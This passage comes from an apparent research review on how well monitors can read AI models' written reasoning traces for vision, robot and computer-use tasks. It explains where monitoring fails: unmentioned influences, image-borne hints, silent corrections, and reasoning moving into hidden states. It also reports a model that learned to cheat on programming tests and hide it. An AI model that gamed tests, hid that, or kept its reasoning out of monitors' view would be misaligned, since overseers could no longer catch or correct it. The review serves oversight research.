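Wu and colleagues call this a lack of faithfulness, meaning that the outcome doesn't match the plan. A robot that reaches for the soup because of its plan but knocks it over would fail their test, even though it would pass the causal test of whether the plan led to the action.

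Their method chooses among the robot model's possible actions without changing the model. After the model writes the next step of its plan, it generates ten candidate sequences of movements. A simulator predicts the outcome of each. GPT-4o then compares the first image of the episode with the predicted final image and decides whether the sequence would achieve the written step. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

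On familiar tasks, this method succeeded 94% to 97% of the time. On new combinations of familiar tasks, it beat earlier methods by up to 15%. Its success rate stayed above 91% when the researchers reworded the instructions or described the objects differently. Changing the background and camera position cut success to 45%, still more than 17% better than the next-best method. Using ten candidates instead of one raised success by 15% on difficult new combinations.

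In these tests, the method could predict the results of actions unusually well because it could try each one in a copy of the same simulator. A real robot would need a learned model of the world or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings, and errors in either could make a bad action look good. GPT-4o also made mistakes, especially about fine contact between the gripper and an object. The method could choose only among ten candidate actions, so it couldn't help if all ten were bad.

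The experiment doesn't show how much the written plan contributed to the gain, because none of the comparison methods used GPT-4o to check outcomes against the user's instruction instead of the plan. The plan breaks a long task into steps that are easier to check. But if it names the wrong object, the method will search for movements that pick up that object.

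## What can a monitor learn from a trace about a nonverbal action?

A monitor is a person or, more often, an automated system that reads a model's trace and flags anything suspicious, so that someone can block the action or look into it. Reading a robot's trace takes less work than simulating the outcome of every movement.

### The argument from necessity

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a trace might reveal what a model is doing. One is that models that misbehave often write things like "Let's hack", or write that they are transferring money because a website told them to. A monitor can use this habit, but a model could lose it, for example if its developers reward short traces.

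The stronger reason is that a Transformer has to use its text as working memory for long chains of dependent steps, so it has to write down some steps of any plan that is too hard to make without writing. If the most dangerous actions need such plans, and if models keep writing in ordinary language, the trace will contain steps that a monitor can read. Korbak and colleagues don't treat this as a guarantee, because other relevant reasoning may stay out of the text and some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

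The argument fits route planning well, since GPT-5.5 could solve few of the picture mazes without writing out its search. It fits most perception and movement badly. In simulation, a robot model trained on written reasoning did almost as well when it acted without writing as a model that always wrote out its reasoning before acting. A monitor that reads such a robot's text is therefore relying on the model's habit of writing out its reasoning, which the model hardly needs to do to perform the task.

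Even when a model does need to write, it may make its mistake before it starts writing. To search a maze, the model first has to decide which cells are walls. If it mistakes a shadow for a wall, the trace will show a careful search of the wrong maze, with no sign of what caused the mistake.

A readable trace is also a weaker safeguard here than in text tasks, because a reader may need the picture to judge what the text means. Physical harm can also happen without a long plan, as when a car hits a cyclist by steering half a metre too far to one side. Korbak and colleagues conclude that when a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning, a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety.

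### What a necessary trace can leave out

The necessity argument has another gap, which researchers have measured on text tasks. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) asked language models to diagnose thyroid patients from facts such as age, sex and laboratory values. They counted the reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of a correct diagnosis without it.

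To find out whether a fact mattered, they deleted it from the record and had the model reason again up to 2,000 times. Suppose the model is right 50% of the time when the record states the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't. Then at least a fifth of its correct diagnoses depended on that fact:

minimum share influenced = (rate with the fact − rate without it) / rate with the fact = (50 − 40) / 50 = 20%

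A monitorable trace should present a fact as an influence at least as often as the fact influences the model's diagnosis. Repeating the fact from the patient's record doesn't count. In Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses, and a note about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%, but the traces almost never presented either as a reason.

These facts mostly affected the answer by influencing the reasoning, although the reasoning did not present them as reasons. To measure how much they affected the final answer directly, the researchers took reasoning written without the fact, added the fact to the record, and asked for the answer at the point where the model had settled on one. This produced only about 7% of the usual effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine note.

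Bürger and colleagues therefore separate four levels of necessity. At the first level, the model may not need to write at all. At the second, it needs to write to reach the answer. At the third, it needs to write to take account of the specific thing the monitor is looking for, and at the fourth, it needs to write to spend many consecutive steps on that thing. They expect monitoring to become reliable only at the fourth level, and earlier experiments that found nearly perfect monitoring were probably at that level.

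Their tasks were harmless and their largest model had 31 billion parameters. The measure also has a loophole, since a trace that named every fact as an influence would get a perfect score. But the levels are useful for nonverbal tasks. The position after each move in a long maze probably reaches the top level, because the model has to keep updating it, while a brightly coloured jacket that makes a driving model brake slightly earlier almost certainly doesn't.

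### Three ways to click the same icon

Suppose a software agent has to archive an email. The screen shows small archive and delete icons side by side. The agent writes "The archive icon is on the left, so I will click the left icon" and then clicks it. This trace is compatible with three situations.

| | From the trace alone | With the screen too | With the click too |
|---|---|---|---|
| The click follows the text, and the text is true | The intended click | The icon is the right one | The agent did what it wrote |
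| The click follows the text, and the text is false | The intended click, but not that it will delete the email | The mistake, before it happens | The agent did what it wrote |
| The agent computes the click alongside the text | Possibly nothing about the cause | Whether the text is true | A mismatch, if there is one |

A supervisor can learn most of what they want from the trace when the click is based on a true sentence in it. The open-weight models that answered questions about overlapping shapes came close to relying on their text in this way on the questions they got right. Zhang blocked parts of their input at the moment they answered, after the text was in place. Blocking the picture changed only 2.1% to 9.0% of answers, while blocking the last written relation changed 10% to 24%. Even when an action is based on a true sentence, a monitor would learn little from the trace about how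 a robot grips or how fast it moves.

When the sentence is false, a monitor that sees only the trace can predict the click correctly and still not know that the agent is about to delete the email. The monitor can't detect the mistake from the wording, because models, including some recent ones, can write confident descriptions even of blank pictures. When Zhang replaced pictures of shapes with plain grey ones, five commercial models nearly always wrote that the shapes were absent, but Gemini 4 Argon described faint shapes, and which one was in front, in 9% to 17% of replies.

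Seeing the screen helps only if the monitor reads it correctly. When Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra judged whether sentences were true of simple drawings, they agreed with Zhang on 23 of 24 sentences. But on the hard set of pictures, about 15% of the relations Claude wrote were false. A monitor that sees no better than Claude would probably miss many of the same mistakes, especially if it is the same model.

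The last situation is the hardest to recognise. If the archive icon was nearly always on the left in training, the agent may have learned to click there whatever it writes. Its sentence is true and its click matches, so a monitor that checks the sentence against the screen and the click will find nothing wrong. Developers could expose the habit before release by editing the sentence or swapping the icons, but a monitor that only watches can't do either.

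A monitor also can't assume that reasoning written before an answer produced that answer. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) tracked the answers of 18 such models as their reasoning grew. The models often favoured their final answer before they wrote anything or within the first few steps. Later steps mostly raised their confidence in it, whether it was right or wrong. But on mathematics with diagrams, the answers of models trained to reason kept improving as they wrote, so the later steps did contribute.

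### When a false sentence is faithful

A model may write "the circle is in front" and answer accordingly while its internal activity still encodes the square in front. The trace is then faithful in the causal sense, because changing the sentence would have changed the answer.

People who ask for faithful reasoning often also want the sentence to report what the model has registered about the picture. The same trace fails by that standard, because Zhang's probe could usually recover the true order from the model's activity at the word that stated a false order.

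A trace can also correctly report what a model registered but be wrong about why it acted. For example, a driving model might describe a red light that its internal states encode, but brake because the car ahead slowed down.

The model may not have been able to use the information the probe found, so calling its false sentence about the circle a lie would be a mistake.

Another kind of monitor could use this gap by comparing the text with a probe and raising an alarm when they disagree. As a made-up example, suppose 100 of 1,000 sentences are false, and the probe is right 90% of the time on both true and false sentences. It would catch 90 of the false ones but also raise an alarm over 90 of the 900 true ones, so half of its alarms would be wrong. Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful when trying again is easy. That is easier for an agent that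 hasn't clicked yet than for a car that has to brake now.

Someone would also have to train the probe on scenes with known answers. That can be done for two overlapping shapes, but it would be much harder for everything that could matter in a kitchen.

### Does checking the image again make the text less useful?

Re-grounding can improve accuracy, but when a model gives a different answer from the one its text supports, a monitor that has read only the text will predict the wrong answer.

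The size of this cost is easy to work out for a question with two options. Let W be the share of written relations that are true, and let r be the share of false ones that the model corrects silently when it answers. Assume that it never abandons a true one. Then:

accuracy = W + (1 − W) × r

agreement with the text = 1 − (1 − W) × r

Accuracy and agreement always add up to 1 + W, so each point of accuracy that the model gains through silent correction lowers the monitor's agreement by one point. The model can avoid this trade-off by writing true sentences in the first place, which raises W, or by putting the correction into the text.

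Commercial models don't seem to silently correct errors in their visible reasoning yet, which would make their answers more accurate but less consistent with the text. In Zhang's tests of six models, the visible reasoning agreed with the answer in every reply where it kept its concluding sentence. On the hard set, 84.7% of the relations that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote were true and 84.7% of its answers were right. It followed every false relation. If it had silently corrected half of them, its accuracy and its agreement with the text would both have been about 92%.

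In the swap test, Claude usually followed the new image over its own text, but it pointed out the correction in only 8% of its replies on the hard set and 33% on the balanced set. Someone reading the conversation would mostly have seen a sentence and an answer that contradicted each other. However, Zhang had asked for only the option letter, so Claude was following instructions when it didn't mention the correction. It may also have explained the change in its hidden reasoning.

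Training can unintentionally make the problem worse. When Zhang trained Qwen3-VL-8B to rely on the picture, only the right answer letter earned a reward, so the model wasn't taught to write "my earlier description was wrong". For a robot, it would make sense to reward the correction as well as the action, and to have the model write the correction before the robot moves.

### What models say about their own processing

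A monitor might also ask a model how it did something, but the answer may not help. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing any steps. One path through the network estimated the sum, another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the one.

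The model's explanation described a valid way to add 36 and 59, but not the method the network had used. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and nothing in its training required the explanation to match its own computation.

Vision-language models show a similar mismatch. Chen (2026), in *Telling Is Not Seeing*, gave 14 of them clear photographs and told them they had blurred vision of a stated severity. The models reported less confidence but recognised the objects as well as before. At the most severe level, 20/940, they still named 84% to 98% of the objects correctly, while people who saw photographs with the matching blur did no better than chance. All 14 models did worse when Chen blurred the photographs themselves.

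The description barely changed the relevant processing inside the open-weight models. In four of them, the probability of the correct object stayed at 0.94 to 0.95, while the strongest real blur reduced it to between 0.05 and 0.10. Probes could recover the object from the models' internal states as easily with the description as without it.

When Chen asked three commercial models to estimate how well people with each level of eyesight would do, their estimates captured 80% to 98% of the real loss in performance. The models therefore had information about how blurred vision affects people, and it affected their reported confidence but not what they recognised.

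Chen had asked the models to answer as a person with poor eyesight, and sounding less sure is part of playing that role, so this isn't a clean test of self-knowledge. The result still gives reason to be wary of statements such as "the camera is foggy, so I will go slowly", which a robot could write because its instructions mention fog. Before relying on such a statement, a developer should check whether the robot's stated uncertainty rises when the lens really is dirty.

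### Measurements on pictures and screens

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues measured monitorability with pictures most directly. They used math problems contained entirely in an image and added a false hint in text, such as a claim that a Stanford professor had chosen B. They kept only problems that the model usually got right without a hint, so if the model then switched to B, the text had overridden a picture it could read.

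Two versions of a monitor then examined the traces. One was told there might have been a hint and looked for its influence. The other had to decide whether the model had relied mainly on the text or on the image. The second version is closer to real use, since a supervisor rarely knows in advance what might mislead a model.

With Qwen2.5-VL, which had no special training to reason, the second monitor did better, even though it wasn't told about the hint. These models rarely mentioned the hint, but their short traces often contradicted the picture. With the Qwen3-VL reasoning models, the monitor that checked for the hint did better, because these models mentioned it more often. They also worked the hint into long, fluent accounts that seemed to be based on the picture, and the second monitor often accepted them.

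A stronger monitor, GPT-5.4-mini, did about as well as the original on the part of the test that the researchers repeated, so the difficulty doesn't seem to come only from a weak monitor. However, the researchers compared traces from just four models, and the reasoning models were also a generation newer than the others, so something other than the training to reason may have made their traces harder to interpret.

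Where the hint appeared also mattered. One subtle hint, a line of computer code that seemed to reveal the rewarded answer, had almost no effect on most models when written as text, but it did influence them when the researchers drew it into the image. A monitor that checks only the written instructions would miss a hint in the image.

There is less evidence about agents that use computers. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) reports that language-model monitors typically detected between 65% and 85% of malicious computer-use tasks, and that all four monitors did worse on these tasks than on ordinary malicious prompts. A harmful task can consist of many clicks that each look harmless. One method tested was summarising the actions before judging them as a whole.

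Those figures don't measure how much an agent's own trace reveals, because the study switched the monitor's chain of thought on and off. Removing it generally made detection moderately worse. The detection rate also counts only malicious tasks, so a monitor that flagged every task would score 100%.

### Training a trace to be informative

Training can make traces more or less useful to a monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that ordinary training shapes a trace to help produce a good output, so the trace may lack the information a monitor needs.

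Robot developers have good reason to shorten traces, since writing them causes delay, but shorter traces can easily lose information. When Anwar and colleagues trained the language model GPT-OSS-120B to write less, its traces' score for completeness and readability on difficult science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Further training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.

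The further training rewards a trace for making the model's actual output more likely than other traces for the same prompt do:

reward = [log p(output | prompt, its own trace) − log(average of p(output | prompt, trace) over the sampled traces)] / length of the output

The reward is zero if the model would produce the same output whatever it had written, so it is close to a test of whether the output depends on the text. A robot whose actions don't depend on the reasons it writes would score badly.

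The method also helped a monitor catch a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide it. The monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating before the training and 37.4% after it, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to just 3.9%. Training the model only to write traces of about the same length raised the detection rate to 3.9%, so the gain came from what the traces contained.

This training may not be good for questions about pictures, because the reward doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true. If the square is in front, writing "The circle is in front" still makes the answer predictable, so it gets a higher reward than a vague but accurate description. The training could therefore push a VLM towards definite claims that it then follows, which is how writing lowered accuracy in Zhang's experiments. A second reward for agreement between the text and the picture, like the one Foutter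 and colleagues used for driving, might prevent this, but the combination would need testing.

### Should the reasoning stay in words?

If traces contain so little information about perception and movement, perhaps models should stop using words for them. Xie and Alanwar argue for this based on what language does for people. Speech carries about 39 bits per second in all 17 languages for which they cite measurements, while the senses take in roughly a billion. Language suits a listener who can take in very little at a time, and a machine that reasons by itself has no such listener. People with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language, can still do arithmetic and algebra and reason about what others are thinking.

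They conclude that a model should use language to communicate with others, but not as its internal format. They acknowledge that people could then no longer audit its reasoning.

Evidence from people shows that thinking doesn't require language, but today's Transformers mostly can't manage long chains of steps without text. The necessity argument rests on that limit. New designs that carry more reasoning in numerical states would remove the limit, and with it the main reason to expect a dangerous plan to show up in writing. It isn't yet clear how much accuracy these designs would add, since some latent visual reasoning works just as well when researchers replace its contents with dummy tokens.

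How much a supervisor would lose without the written trace depends on the task. The trace already leaves out most of what matters in a grasp or a glance at two icons, and a camera view of the result is more useful. But when a model makes a sequence of purchases or plans a route through a building, the written steps may be the only early sign that something is wrong. A sensible compromise would be to keep goals and plans in text and let the model handle shapes, positions and forces in numbers. Several robot systems already work roughly this way.

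The compromise depends on the plan staying in the text. A model that can keep a few spatial steps in its internal states might learn to keep a few steps of a plan there too. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) recommends measuring which dangerous tasks a model can do without its chain of thought. For a robot or a computer-using agent, that would mean turning off the chain of thought and measuring how much of a long, harmful task it can still complete.

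The same roadmap suggests training a second model to translate unreadable reasoning into text. This could restore some oversight, but a translation can be fluent and wrong, like a description of a blank picture. The translation would have to pass the tests that ordinary traces often fail. For example, if researchers alter the internal states so that the robot reaches for a different cup, the translation should name the new cup before the arm moves.
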